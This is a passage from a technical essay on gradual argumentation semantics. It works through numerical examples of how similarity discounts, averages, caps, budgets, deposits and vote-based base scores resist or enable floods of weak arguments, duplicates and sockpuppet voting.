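The most direct defence against copies is to reduce their strengths before adding them up. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David (2021) use an adjustment function to reduce attackers' strengths according to how similar the attackers are to each other, before the usual aggregation and influence steps. Similarity ranges from 0 for completely different arguments to 1 for identical ones.

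Their example has three attackers of strength 1, which all argue for lower taxes. One promises better living standards, another promises a better quality of life, and the last promises better healthcare and social justice. Amgoud and David treat living standards and quality of life as the same point, and healthcare as partly similar to it, with a similarity of α. The adjustment function can keep the argument about living standards at 1, reduce the one about quality of life to 0 and leave the healthcare argument with 1 − α. These add up to 2 − α. If the claim under attack has a base score of 1, the h-categoriser then gives it:

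final strength = 1 / (1 + 2 − α) = 1 / (3 − α)

If α is 0.5, the claim scores 0.4, exactly as if nobody had filed the duplicate. Without the adjustment it would score 0.25.

Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues (2018) introduced the first methods of this kind in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*. They wanted scores that resist sockpuppets, people who repeat similar arguments under false identities. They considered merging similar arguments inadequate, and a debate about immortality on the online platform Argüman shows why. One participant argues that nobody has ever reached the age of 150, so we should not expect to. Another argues that everyone in history has died, so immortality looks less and less possible. Somebody replies that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This answers the argument about past deaths but not the one about reaching 150, and merging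 the two would make the reply count against both.

They propose three ways to keep such arguments separate and still discount the overlap:

- Readjustment compares each attacker with every other one. For each pair it averages the two strengths and multiplies the result by (2 − similarity) / 2. The attacker's new strength is the average over all its pairs.
- Grouping collects arguments that are all similar to each other above some threshold, averages the strengths within each group and adds up the averages. It repeats this for every relevant threshold and takes a weighted average of the totals.
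- Novelty ranks the attackers from strongest to weakest and counts only the part of each that the stronger ones do not already contain.

In the debate about immortality, three arguments attack a claim that starts with a strength of 1. The argument about reaching 150 has a strength of 1, the one about past deaths has 0.333 after the reply, and the third has 0.75. The first two have an assumed similarity of 0.9. The third has a similarity of 0.5 to the first and 0.1 to the second.

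| Method | Total strength of the attackers | Claim's final strength |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 2.083 | 0.324 |
| Readjustment | 1.537 | 0.394 |
| Grouping | 1.461 | 0.406 |
| Novelty | 1.405 | 0.416 |

These similarities conflict with the paper's own definition. If the argument about reaching 150 shares nine tenths of its content with one attacker and half with another, the two attackers must share at least four tenths, but the example gives them only one tenth. A judge who rates similarity one pair at a time could easily make the same mistake, since a hundred arguments form 4,950 pairs.

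Amgoud and David added two more methods. *An Adjustment Function for Dealing with Similarities* (2020) uses the h-categoriser itself to calculate the discount. It treats similar attackers as if they attacked each other, with more force the more alike they are, so they share the reduction. Their 2021 paper instead takes the attackers in a fixed order and multiplies each one's strength by 1 minus its greatest similarity to any earlier attacker.

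Neither paper tested these methods on a flood, but their formulas show what would happen. In the standard example, the claim starts at 0.5. The middle column below gives its score after a hundred exact copies of one attacker of strength 0.05. The last column gives its score after the attacker of strength 0.9 and a hundred copies of that attacker, each written so badly that the judge rates it at 0.05.

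| Method | 100 copies of a weak attacker | Strong attacker and 100 weak copies of it |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| Readjustment | 0.143 | 0.127 |
| Sharing (2020) | 0.179 | 0.166 |
| Grouping | 0.476 | 0.472 |
| Novelty, or fixed order from the strongest (2021) | 0.476 | 0.263 |

If copies added nothing, the scores would be 0.476 and 0.263. Only the novelty and fixed-order methods produce both scores. Readjustment removes half of the flood's strength, however many copies it contains, so it takes 36 copies instead of 18 to match the strong attacker. Under the sharing method, every copy with a positive strength keeps some of it, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of copies. A thousand copies of one weak objection would lower the claim's score to 0.066 with this method, which is below the score that a hundred different objections produce without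 any discount.

### Using the discount against an opponent

Grouping has the opposite weakness. It averages the strengths of identical arguments, so weak copies of a strong argument lower its effect. The claim's defender can exploit this by rewriting her opponent's best objection badly and submitting it a hundred times. The objection then loses almost all its effect, and the claim's strength recovers from 0.263 to 0.472. Under readjustment, a single bad copy works best, raising the claim to 0.339. Without any counterargument, the defender gains as much as she would from a rebuttal of strength 0.9 under the ordinary h-categoriser.

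Amgoud and colleagues knew that a weak copy could soften a strong attack. They consider averaging reasonable if the base scores come from votes, since people may vote differently on two versions of the same argument, for example because one is more provocative. They would keep the stronger version if the scores reflect the credibility of sources. Averaging is unsafe in either case if opponents can write the copies.

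The fixed order has a similar weakness if it starts with the wrong argument. Amgoud and David allow the discount to fall on the weaker of two similar arguments, on the stronger, or on both. If it falls on the stronger, one bad copy rated 0.05 replaces an identical argument rated 0.9, and the claim rises to 0.476. Putting the entire discount on the weaker argument prevents this, as does the sharing method, which leaves the two arguments with a combined strength of 0.903.

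Amgoud and David pointed out another flaw in readjustment in 2020. Adding an unrelated argument with a strength of 0 can increase the attackers' total strength, because the averaging gives the new argument a positive strength. Suppose an opponent files the same attacking argument twice, each with a strength of 0.9. Readjustment correctly reduces the total from 1.8 to 0.9, or 0.45 per copy. If she then adds a worthless argument on another subject, which the judge rates at 0, readjustment raises it to 0.45 as well, and the total rises to 1.35. With many such arguments, the total approaches 1.8 again, as if the duplicate had not been discounted. Rating bad arguments at 0 would otherwise be the best protection against a flood, but here it doesn't stop them from adding to the total.

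### Paraphrases and recombined premises

All these methods take the similarity scores as given, and a debater can try to keep those scores low. A program can easily find and ban exact copies, but Kovařík and Carey note that the judge has to enforce a ban on rephrased points. Amgoud and colleagues call measuring similarity between texts "quite challenging", because very small differences in wording can change the meaning considerably.

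A judge who recognises paraphrases well but not perfectly still leaves room for a flood. Suppose she gives every pair of paraphrases the same similarity s, and the scoring uses the fixed order from 2021. The first paraphrase then counts in full and each later one keeps a share of 1 − s. The number of paraphrases of strength 0.05 needed to match one attacker of strength 0.9 is:

n = 1 + 17 / (1 − s)

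| Similarity between paraphrases | Paraphrases needed to match the strong attacker | Claim after 100 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 0.142 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 0.245 |
| 0.9 | 171 | 0.324 |
| 0.99 | 1,701 | 0.455 |
| 1 | no number is enough | 0.476 |

Even at a similarity of 0.9, the discount only means that a debater needs about ten times as many arguments to get the same effect, which is a small obstacle for someone who can generate text almost for free.

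Comparing the logical structure of arguments avoids the problem of wording but creates others. *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments* (Amgoud and David, 2018) represents an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion. One of its measures divides the number of premises two arguments share by the total number of distinct premises in the two arguments. It then combines this figure with a comparison of the conclusions, using weights the user chooses.

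Under this measure, two premises match only if they are logically equivalent. The single premise "the street is narrow and busy" matches neither "the street is narrow" nor "the street is busy". An argument that states both facts in one premise therefore has no premises in common with an argument that states them separately, although the two contain the same information. If the arguments have the same conclusion and the measure gives premises and conclusions equal weight, their similarity is only 0.5.

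If an argument rests on five facts, a debater can group them into premises in 52 ways. All 52 versions have the same content, but each counts as a separate argument, so each can lower the claim's score a little more. Splitting every combined premise into single facts before comparing arguments would stop this trick.

A debater with ten facts can also recombine them into 120 different arguments of three facts each. If each argument has a strength of 0.05 and the judge doesn't discount similar arguments, together they lower the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.071. Suppose instead that the judge uses the 2021 method, measures similarity as the share of facts that two arguments have in common, and takes the arguments in alphabetical order. Each argument after the first shares two of its three facts with an earlier one, so it keeps a third of its strength, and the claim ends at 0.165.

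The novelty method handles this case much better because it compares each argument with all the stronger ones together. Each fact counts only once, so the 120 arguments have the strength of three and a third separate ones, and the claim ends at 0.429. Amgoud and colleagues introduced comparisons with whole sets because comparing pairs can miss differences in overall repetition. In their example, two groups of three arguments look equally repetitive when compared pair by pair, but one group uses six premises in total and the other uses seven. However, someone must supply similarities for whole sets of arguments, which is practical only if they can be calculated from a list of the underlying facts.

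### Split points and shared sources

Splitting one point into several is harder to detect than repeating it, because the parts differ. In the town council example, suppose the only objection to closing the high street is that buses would need a longer route. An objection of strength 0.5 lowers the proposal's score from 0.6 to 0.4. An opponent could instead file ten objections, each about the delay on a different bus route. If the judge rates each at 0.2, the proposal's score falls to 0.2. All ten depend on the same detour, but the opponent doesn't have to state it in each one. A program that compares their stated premises may therefore find only different routes and passengers, with no overlap.

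The discount can err because similarity is different from dependence. If twenty newspapers report one agency's story in different words, the discount will miss most of the repetition. It will also treat a second laboratory's result as redundant if two laboratories measure the same quantity independently but describe their findings in almost identical sentences. If each result is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the two together should raise a judge's probability for the claim from 50% to 99%, but counting them as one result raises it only to 91%.

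The logical measure from 2018 penalises honest agreement even when the arguments share no evidence. If premises and conclusions have equal weight, two arguments with the same conclusion have a similarity of at least 0.5. With that discount, the first of the twenty independent pieces of evidence from the start of this section would keep its full weight and each of the others would get half, so the judge would reach 87% instead of 97%. Amgoud and David avoid this in the 2021 tax example, where they give a similarity of 0 to another argument for lower taxes that rests on completely different evidence.

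A judge has to know where evidence came from to discount it correctly. Copied errors and unusual phrases can reveal a common source, but the best evidence of independence often lies outside the argument, for example in who collected the data and whether they had seen the earlier results. The rules could require a debater who wants credit for twenty sources to name them, which would let her opponent trace several back to the same place. This shifts some of the work from the judge to the debaters, although checking the sources still takes time.

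The max-based rule is a cruder remedy. It makes copies harmless without anyone having to recognise them, but it also ignores independent corroboration. A limit on how much each side may submit deals more directly with splitting, because ten small objections use up space even if nobody notices that they are parts of one.

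## Averages, caps and budgets

A designer can also leave the individual arguments alone and control their combined effect. The judge might average the strengths instead of adding them, cap the total, ignore arguments below a certain strength, or allow each side only a fixed amount of argument. These methods don't require anyone to recognise copies or trace sources. But each one changes what a debater gains by filing another argument, which gives her a new way to cheat. Unless a source is named, the figures below come from applying the formulas to the standard example, where a claim of strength 0.5 faces either one attacker of strength 0.9 or a hundred attackers of strength 0.05.

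### Averaging

The simplest change is to replace the sum in the h-categoriser with an average:

final strength = base score / (1 + average strength of the attackers)

The hundred weak attackers have an average strength of 0.05, so they count as one attacker of 0.05 and leave the claim at 0.476. The strong attacker still lowers the claim to 0.263. A flooder gains nothing by adding more weak arguments after the first.

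Unfortunately, an average also falls when someone adds a weak attacker, and the formula doesn't account for who filed it. A defender can therefore file weak objections to their own claim to dilute the effect of a strong one.

| Feeble attackers (0.05) that the defender adds | Average strength | Claim's final strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.339 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.441 |
| 99 | 0.059 | 0.472 |

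The first feeble objection helps her as much as a rebuttal of strength 0.9 would under the ordinary h-categoriser, and she doesn't have to find anything wrong with the strong attacker. An honest critic can also weaken her own case. If she follows her objection of strength 0.9 with another good one of strength 0.5, the average drops to 0.7 and the claim's strength rises to 0.294.

The judge could average only the objections that the opposing side filed. This stops the dilution, but the critic then does best to file only her strongest objection, so the rule ends up working like the max-based rule. On an open platform, the defender could still pose as a critic under another name.

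A weighted average may not even stop the original flood. *A model to support collective reasoning* (2020), for example, describes online debates about proposals such as a new sports centre. Participants link the proposal to its consequences, rate each consequence from −1 to 1, and rate from 0 to 1 how far they accept each link. The model estimates the proposal's value as the average rating of its consequences, weighted by how far people accept the links. The paper uses this estimate to check whether a person's opinion of the proposal fits her opinions of its consequences.

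Suppose a judge used the same average to score the proposal, which has one good consequence, rated 1, with a link accepted at 0.9. An opponent adds bad consequences, rated −1, with far-fetched links accepted at only 0.05. Eighteen of them bring the estimate from 1 to 0, and a hundred bring it to −0.69. The break-even count is 18 again because the weights add up just as strengths do in a sum. The opponent can also dilute the estimate with neutral consequences. Nine of these, each rated 0 with a fully accepted link, reduce it from 1 to 0.09.

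### One divisor for the whole graph

An average divides each argument's attack total by that argument's number of attackers. *Attacker and Defender Counting Approach for Abstract Argumentation* (Pu, Luo and colleagues, 2015) proposed the counting semantics, which uses the same divisor for every argument in the graph. Researchers still study it, and Al Anaissy and colleagues included it among their four semantics in 2024.

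The idea is to count all of an argument's direct and indirect attackers and defenders. An attacker counts against the argument, an attacker of that attacker counts for it, and so on along every chain. In a graph with circles the raw counts explode. One of the paper's examples has only four arguments, yet it contains about 3.5 × 10²⁰ different paths of 100 steps between two of them. Pu and colleagues therefore shrink the counts in two ways. A damping factor α, between 0 and 1, gives longer chains less weight. A normalisation factor N, which is the largest number of attackers that any argument in the graph has, keeps all strengths between 0 and 1. Every argument starts at 1, and the result satisfies:

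final strength = 1 − (α / N) × sum of the attackers' final strengths

(This α has nothing to do with the one that Doder and colleagues use to trade number against quality.)

With α set to 0.9, a claim with one unanswered attacker scores 0.1 if there is nothing else in the graph, and so does a claim with a hundred. When both are in the same graph, N is 100 for both, so the first claim scores 0.991 and the second still scores 0.1. Pu and colleagues therefore warn that the strengths are relative and have meaning only when compared with each other.

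Unconnected arguments can also change the ranking. Pu, Luo and Luo (2015) point out in *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* that the ranking violates independence. A graph and its separate parts can have different values of N, which can produce different rankings.

In a small example, claim X has two attackers, each with two replies, and claim Y has one attacker with no replies. Someone then starts an unrelated dispute in the same graph, and one argument in it gets four attackers.

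| | N | Claim X | Claim Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the unrelated dispute | 2 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| With the unrelated dispute | 4 | 0.753 | 0.775 |

X was well ahead of Y and is now behind, even though Y's supporter added nothing to the debate about X and Y. Each direct attacker's effect is divided by N once, but each reply's effect is divided by N twice, because it reaches the claim through an attacker. A larger N therefore weakens replies more than direct attacks, which hurts X because its case depends on its replies.

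The counting semantics lacks the base scores that the standard example needs. One simple way to add them is to multiply its formula by the claim's base score. The claim then scores 0.478 under the flood and 0.095 under the strong attacker. The defender can then add a hundred weak attackers against an unrelated argument, which raises N to 100 and her claim's score to 0.496. This repeats the dilution trick, but it is harder to notice because nothing near the claim has changed.

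The rules that combine an aggregation step with an influence step don't have this problem. Potyka and Booth prove that they all satisfy independence, because each argument's strength depends only on its own base score, attackers and supporters. A designer who prefers the counting semantics could fix N before the debate, but scores could then fall below 0 if an argument had more attackers than she expected.

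### Slower responses

Another approach is to keep the sum and make the claim respond to it less. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, adds a setting κ, called conservativeness, to quadratic energy and DF-QuAD. Both rules divide the combined strength of the attackers and supporters by κ before changing the base score. For quadratic energy, when the attackers are stronger, this gives:

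final strength = base score / (1 + (E / κ)²)

A κ of 1 is the ordinary rule. With a κ of 5, a flood has to be five times as large to have the same effect, and the hundred weak attackers lower the claim to 0.25 instead of 0.019. But the strong attacker now barely matters, leaving the claim at 0.484. The flood does 16 times as much damage as the strong attacker, compared with about twice as much under the ordinary rule, because squaring shrinks small totals most. The break-even count is still 18, whatever κ is. Conservativeness protects the claim from all criticism, but it protects it more from good criticism than from a flood.

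Potyka introduced κ for a different reason, to make the calculation settle when arguments attack or support each other in circles. In his example where two arguments alternate between the same two states, a κ of 2.1 is enough for quadratic energy and 1.9 for DF-QuAD. But guaranteeing that the calculation settles in general can leave attackers with almost no effect. For quadratic energy, the guarantee requires κ to exceed twice the largest number of attackers and supporters that any argument has. If one argument has a hundred attackers, κ must be more than 200, and an attacker of strength 0.9 would then lower a claim of 0.5 by about 0.00001.

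The two rules differ in whether they are open-minded, meaning that enough contrary arguments can push a claim's score arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Quadratic energy is open-minded for every κ because its sum can grow without limit. DF-QuAD stops being open-minded when κ exceeds 1, because its attack total never exceeds 1. With a κ of 2, for example, no claim can lose more than half of its base score under DF-QuAD.

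Potyka and Booth define two versions of conservativeness that depend on the quality of the arguments. Under absolute conservativeness, attackers cannot push a claim's strength below its base score or 1 minus the strength of the strongest attacker, whichever is lower. Supporters cannot raise it above its base score or the strength of the strongest supporter, whichever is higher. Relative conservativeness is weaker and limits only the share of the distance to 0 or 1 that the claim's strength can move.

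Their TAC semantics satisfies the absolute version. It subtracts the strongest attacker from the strongest supporter to get a balance, a, and then:

if a is negative: final strength = the smaller of base score and 1 + a

otherwise: final strength = the larger of base score and a

For a claim without supporters, this is the same as the trust-based rule, so the flood has no effect and the strong attacker leaves the claim at 0.1. TAC is not open-minded, because one supporter of any strength permanently keeps the balance above −1. It can also be too cautious. If every source in a truth-discovery problem starts at 0.5 and every claim at 0, no claim can rise above 0.5, however many sources agree on it.

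Their CRC semantics is both open-minded and relatively conservative. It also looks at the strongest argument on each side, but lets the totals decide how much weight each of the two gets:

a = λ × strongest supporter − (1 − λ) × strongest attacker

λ = sum of supporters / (sum of supporters + sum of attackers)

The balance a then goes into DF-QuAD's influence step. If a claim has only attackers, λ is 0 and only the strongest attacker matters. The flood leaves the claim at 0.475, while the strong attacker leaves it at 0.05. This protects the claim very well against the flood, but enough strong attackers can still overcome any support.

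The protection weakens when a claim has arguments on both sides, because λ still depends on sums. Suppose a supporter of strength 0.9 has raised the claim to 0.95. The flood's total of 5 is far larger than 0.9, so λ falls to 0.15 and the claim drops to 0.547. The weak attackers cannot push the claim far below its base score, but they can remove most of the strong supporter's weight. A defender can do the same to an attacker. If the strong attacker has reduced her claim to 0.05, a hundred supporters of strength 0.05 raise it to 0.453 without answering the objection.

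| Rule | Open-minded | After the strong attacker | After the flood | With one supporter of 0.9 | With that supporter and the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy, κ = 1 | yes | 0.276 | 0.019 | 0.724 | 0.028 |
| Quadratic energy, κ = 5 | yes | 0.484 | 0.25 | 0.516 | 0.299 |
| DF-QuAD, κ = 2 | no | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.725 | 0.476 |
| TAC | no | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| CRC | yes | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.547 |

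TAC resists the flood best in both situations, and it does so by never counting anything.

### Thresholds and the strongest few

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) calls DF-QuAD and quadratic energy two of the most popular gradual semantics. It notes that, of the two, only quadratic energy is strictly monotone, meaning that every extra attacker with positive strength changes the strength of the argument it attacks. A cut-off is designed to remove this property.

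Suppose the judge ignores every argument with a final strength below 0.1 and applies the h-categoriser to the rest. This removes the whole flood, and the claim stays at 0.5. The flooder can respond by improving each argument just enough to get a rating of 0.11. Nine of these outweigh the strong attacker, and a hundred reduce the claim to 0.042, lower than the original flood left it. The threshold sets a minimum strength for each argument but doesn't limit how many there are. Rating errors also let some arguments through. If the judge mistakenly rates one in ten of the original weak arguments at 0.12, ten of the hundred survive and lower the claim to 0.227.

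The threshold solves the problem of refuted arguments that still count. A reply of strength 0.11 reduces an argument rated 0.11 to 0.099, which is below the threshold, so the argument is removed. A hundred such replies restore the claim to 0.5. But a mediocre reply can remove a small piece of genuine evidence just as easily.

Counting only the k strongest attackers limits how many can affect the claim. With k set to 5, the flood, however large, contributes 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and leaves the claim at 0.40. The next table also includes a case with ten good attackers of strength 0.5 each.

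| Attackers counted | Claim after the flood | Claim after ten good attackers | Lowest possible score for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (max-based rule) | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.143 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.005 |

A k of 5 seems a decent compromise. The good case does far more damage than the flood, and several good arguments still count for more than one. As long as k is below 18, no number of attackers at 0.05 can match the one at 0.9. A debater without a strong argument needs five that score just over 0.18 each to beat it, which gives her a reason to write better arguments.

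She can also pack several points into each argument, as under the max-based rule, or submit many worthless arguments and hope the judge overrates some. When there are many arguments, counting only the highest-rated ones picks out the judge's errors. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of rating a worthless argument at 0.5. Among 300 worthless arguments, the judge will make six such mistakes on average, and five are enough to take all the places and lower the claim's score to 0.143.

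The judge must also read every argument before she can know which five are strongest. If she instead reads five at random, the defender can hide the strong attacker by filing a hundred weak ones against her own claim. The judge then has about a 5% chance of reading the strong one, and the claim's average score rises from 0.263 to 0.392.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, studied this reading limit in deliberative polls, where people vote after seeing arguments about a proposal. Each voter sees only a fixed number of the submitted arguments. A published rule chooses them using their endorsements and the links showing which arguments rebut or reinforce others, without interpreting the text. The researchers simulated the voters with software agents in about 17,000 runs on two propositions, and measured the share of the reasons then in circulation that each voter's selection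 covered.

When a coalition flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34. With link weights adjusted for the number of authors, it fell to 0.44. Coalition members could try to defeat the adjustment by co-signing each other's links, but this made them steadily weaker. Syed and colleagues compared the attack with a control matched for rate and volume, and attribute about four fifths of the damage to the sameness of the arguments. During a flood, a random selection covered more reasons than their rule did, although the rule put varied reasons nearer the top of the list. The simulation did not measure how the votes would have changed, but it suggests that a cap on reading shifts the contest to getting into the selection, where repetition still helps.

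### Fixed budgets of strength

A budget gives each side a fixed total strength to divide among its arguments as it chooses. For example, an attacking side with a total of 0.9 could put it all into one argument or split it evenly among many. Whether splitting helps depends on the rule for combining the arguments' strengths.

| Rule | One argument of 0.9 | 18 arguments of 0.05 | 100 arguments of 0.009 |
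|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| Max-based | 0.263 | 0.476 | 0.496 |
| Card-based | 0.172 | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Splitting an argument into several with the same total strength makes no difference under any rule that uses only the sum. Under DF-QuAD, splitting loses strength, because two attackers of strength x and y combine to x + y − xy, which is less than x + y. The card-based rule rewards splitting so heavily that a strength budget is useless there.

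If a debater decides how much of the budget each argument gets, she can assign 0.9 to nonsense, and quality no longer matters. The judge could prevent this by multiplying each argument's rating by the share the debater gives it. A debater whose arguments are all rated 0.05 then gets a total of 0.05 however she divides her budget, and the claim stays at 0.476. A debater with an argument rated 0.9 can put her whole budget on it and lower the claim to 0.263. The total is a weighted average that the opponent cannot dilute, because each side divides only its own budget. The drawback is that twenty independent clues rated 0.05 count no more than one.

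The judge could instead rate arguments as usual and scale them all down whenever one side's total exceeds a cap. With a cap of 1, the flood's total falls from 5 to 1 and the claim ends at 0.25. This limits the damage, but the flood still lowers the claim's score slightly more than the strong attacker does.

The cap also makes filler useful as a backup in case a strong attacker is refuted. Suppose a critic files the strong attacker together with the flood, for a total of 5.9. The defender refutes the strong attacker with a rebuttal of 0.9, but the total only falls to about 5.5, which is still above the cap, so the claim stays at 0.25. Even if she also answers all hundred weak arguments equally well, the total is about 3.1 and the claim remains at 0.25.

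### Limits on moves and words

Limits on moves or words are easier to apply because nobody has to rate arguments to check them. If each side may file five arguments, five weak ones leave the claim at 0.40, the same as when only the five strongest count. With a limit, though, the debater chooses the five and the judge reads only those, so a debater cannot submit 300 and hope for mistakes. Debaters can still pack several arguments into one move, and a limit on moves gives them more reason to.

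A word limit discourages packing, because a long argument uses up more of the limit. But it can still reward flooding if strengths are simply added, because the debater then gains most from the arguments with the most strength per word. Suppose a weak argument has a strength of 0.05 and takes 20 words. Eighteen of these add up to 0.9 and take 360 words, so flooding is more efficient than making a single argument of strength 0.9 if that argument would take more than 360 words. Many good arguments are longer than that once they include their evidence.

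Equal word limits also preserve the basic advantage of the Gish gallop. If a false point takes 20 words and its refutation takes 100, an opponent with the same allowance can answer only a fifth of the points. A limit on moves avoids this, since each reply uses one move however long it is. Using both limits solves some of these problems, but the designer must then guess how long a fair reply needs to be.

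### Charges and deposits

A charge makes the budget flexible, since a debater can always file another argument if she thinks it is worth the price. In the earlier cost model, a flat charge of 0.001 of the stake still allowed a flood of 80 weak arguments under the h-categoriser. Suppose instead that the first argument costs 0.001, the second 0.002 and so on. The tenth still lowers the claim's strength by slightly more than it costs, but the eleventh does not, so the debater stops at ten and the claim ends at 0.333 instead of 0.1.

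If the charge rises with each argument an account files, debaters have a reason to create false identities. One account is charged 0.055 in total for ten arguments, while ten accounts that file one argument each are charged only 0.01 in total.

A deposit separates good arguments from bad ones better than a charge does. The debater pays it for every argument and gets it back if the judge upholds the point. Suppose the deposit is 0.03, and the judge upholds 10% of worthless arguments and 90% of sound ones. A worthless argument then costs 0.027 on average, but the first one gains at most 0.024, so the debater has no reason to file any, even if rejected arguments stay in the sum. A sound argument costs only 0.003 on average, and a debater with many sound arguments of just 0.05 each could profitably file 38 of them. The judge's occasional mistakes matter less here because they mostly average out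 over a hundred arguments. But she has to check every point, and a poor debater may be unable to afford the deposits for an honest case.

### When the truth needs more arguments

A limit on quantity works only if a good case fits within it, and some good cases do not. Suppose two rival claims both start at 0.5, each side attacks the other's claim, and the judge uses the h-categoriser. The false claim faces 40 small, independent objections, each rated 0.05. The true claim faces a single misleading objection rated 0.5, whose author can add as much filler as the rules allow. The judge recognises the filler as poor and rates it at 0.01.

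| Arguments allowed per side | True claim | False claim | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.4 | false |
| 12 | 0.311 | 0.313 | false |
| 40 | 0.265 | 0.167 | true |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.167 | false |

The true claim wins only if the limit is between 13 and 150, because a lower limit cuts off the evidence and a higher one lets the filler in. The designer therefore has to know, before the debate starts, roughly how much evidence the true claim needs. No limit gives the right result if the judge can't tell the filler from the genuine evidence and rates both at 0.05, because the dishonest side can then match every small objection and also has the misleading one.

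The honest debater might get around a tight limit by combining her 40 objections into a few long arguments, if the judge rates those arguments fairly.

Whoever sets the limit has a lot of power, since moving it from 40 to 5 changes the winner in the example. In a debate between two AI systems, a program can count moves and words, and both sides can know the limit in advance. On an open platform, the operator must also decide who belongs to which side, which accounts are the same person, and where one argument ends and the next begins. Syed and colleagues argue that in a binding vote, the rule for selecting arguments should be public, anyone should be able to recompute its results, and voters should be able to set its parameters. But if the rule is public, flooders also know exactly what to aim for. In Syed and colleagues' simulations, flooding with identical reasons worked even though participants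 had authenticated identities, because a coalition of real people can divide the job among its members.

| Defence | Claim after the standard flood | What it stops | What it newly permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the attackers | 0.476 | gains from adding weak attackers | diluting a strong objection with feeble ones |
| One divisor for the whole graph | 0.478 (adapted to base scores) | totals that grow without limit | changing a ranking through an unrelated dispute |
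| Quadratic energy with κ = 5 | 0.25 | quick collapse under a small flood | ignoring a single strong objection |
| CRC semantics | 0.475 | floods against unsupported claims | drowning out a strong argument on the other side |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 0.5 | arguments rated below the line | a flood rated just above it |
| Five strongest attackers | 0.40 | any effect of the sixth and later | packing, and mass filing to exploit rating errors |
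| Cap of 1 on the total | 0.25 | losses beyond half the base score | filler that shields good arguments from rebuttal |
| Ratings multiplied by budget shares | 0.476 | gains from splitting | dismissing evidence that comes in small pieces |
| Five moves per side | 0.40 | long floods and unread arguments | packing, and wins against truths that need a long case |
| Rising charge per argument | 0.333 (flood stops at ten) | large floods from one account | splitting the flood among false identities |
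| Refundable deposit of 0.03 | 0.5 (flood never starts) | arguments that usually fail a check | pricing out debaters who cannot afford the deposit |

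## Who sets the starting scores

The standard flood works only because somebody gave each worthless argument a base score of 0.05. None of them would have counted with a base score of 0. Designers usually take base scores from a fixed default, votes or a language model.

### Fixed defaults

The simplest method gives every argument the same starting score. In *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues (2024) mention this option for arguments that count as equal at the start. Otherwise, they let the scores vary with attributes such as the authority of the source or the credibility of the premises.

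A fixed default makes flooding very easy because good and bad arguments start with the same score. If every attacker starts at 0.5, one excellent objection lowers the claim from 0.5 to 0.333 under the h-categoriser, and two worthless ones lower it to 0.25. The max-based rule doesn't help much. It ignores the second worthless objection, but the first still lowers the claim as much as the excellent one would.

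### Votes

Online platforms can let their users set the scores. João Leite and João Martins proposed this in 2011 in their work on social argumentation, where people vote for or against each argument. Their function is:

base score = votes for / (votes for + votes against + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when an argument has no votes, and the argument then scores 0. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues compare this function with another earlier one, which also uses the share of favourable votes but gives an argument without votes 0.5. Both functions give 0 to an argument that everyone rejects.

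Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues wanted to rule that out. Their "resistance" principle requires every base score to stay above 0, so that no number of hostile votes can discard an argument completely. They describe it as a safeguard against trolls and concede that it is open to discussion. Their own function is:

base score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × d))

Here d is the number of votes for minus the number against, divided by the total number of votes. They set α, which controls how strongly votes affect the score, to 2.5. An argument that everyone approves then gets 0.924, and one that everyone rejects gets about 0.076.

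This minimum is higher than the 0.05 in the standard flood. A hundred attackers that every voter rejected have a total strength of 7.6 and lower the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.058 under the h-categoriser. The ratio between the highest and lowest possible scores is e^α, or about 12.2, so thirteen arguments that every voter rejected outweigh one that every voter approved.

| α | Score if all voters reject | Score if 40% approve | Rejected arguments needed to outweigh a unanimously approved one | Claim after 100 rejected attackers |
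|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.378 | 13 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.269 | 149 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.119 | 22,027 | 0.498 |

A larger α nearly removes the problem, but it also lowers the scores of arguments that a large minority accepts. At an α of 10, an argument with 40% approval gets less than a third of the score it gets at 2.5.

### Fake accounts

All three functions depend on the proportion of favourable votes and hardly at all on their number. A flooder can therefore vote for each of her own arguments as soon as she files it, which gives it a score of at least 0.92 until somebody votes against it. A large ε would prevent this. With an ε of 20, an argument with a single favourable vote scores only 0.048 under Leite and Martins' function, but a good argument then needs 180 favourable votes to reach 0.9, even if nobody votes against it.

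Honest voters can push the scores back down, but that takes far more work than raising them. Suppose a flooder posts a hundred worthless attackers and votes for all of them from one fake account, while twenty honest users vote against each one. Under the proportional functions, each attacker scores 1/21, or 0.048, and the claim falls to 0.087, even though the honest users have cast 2,000 votes. If only four of them vote on each argument, the attackers score 0.2 and the claim falls to 0.024. The result is the same if all twenty vote but the flooder has five fake accounts.

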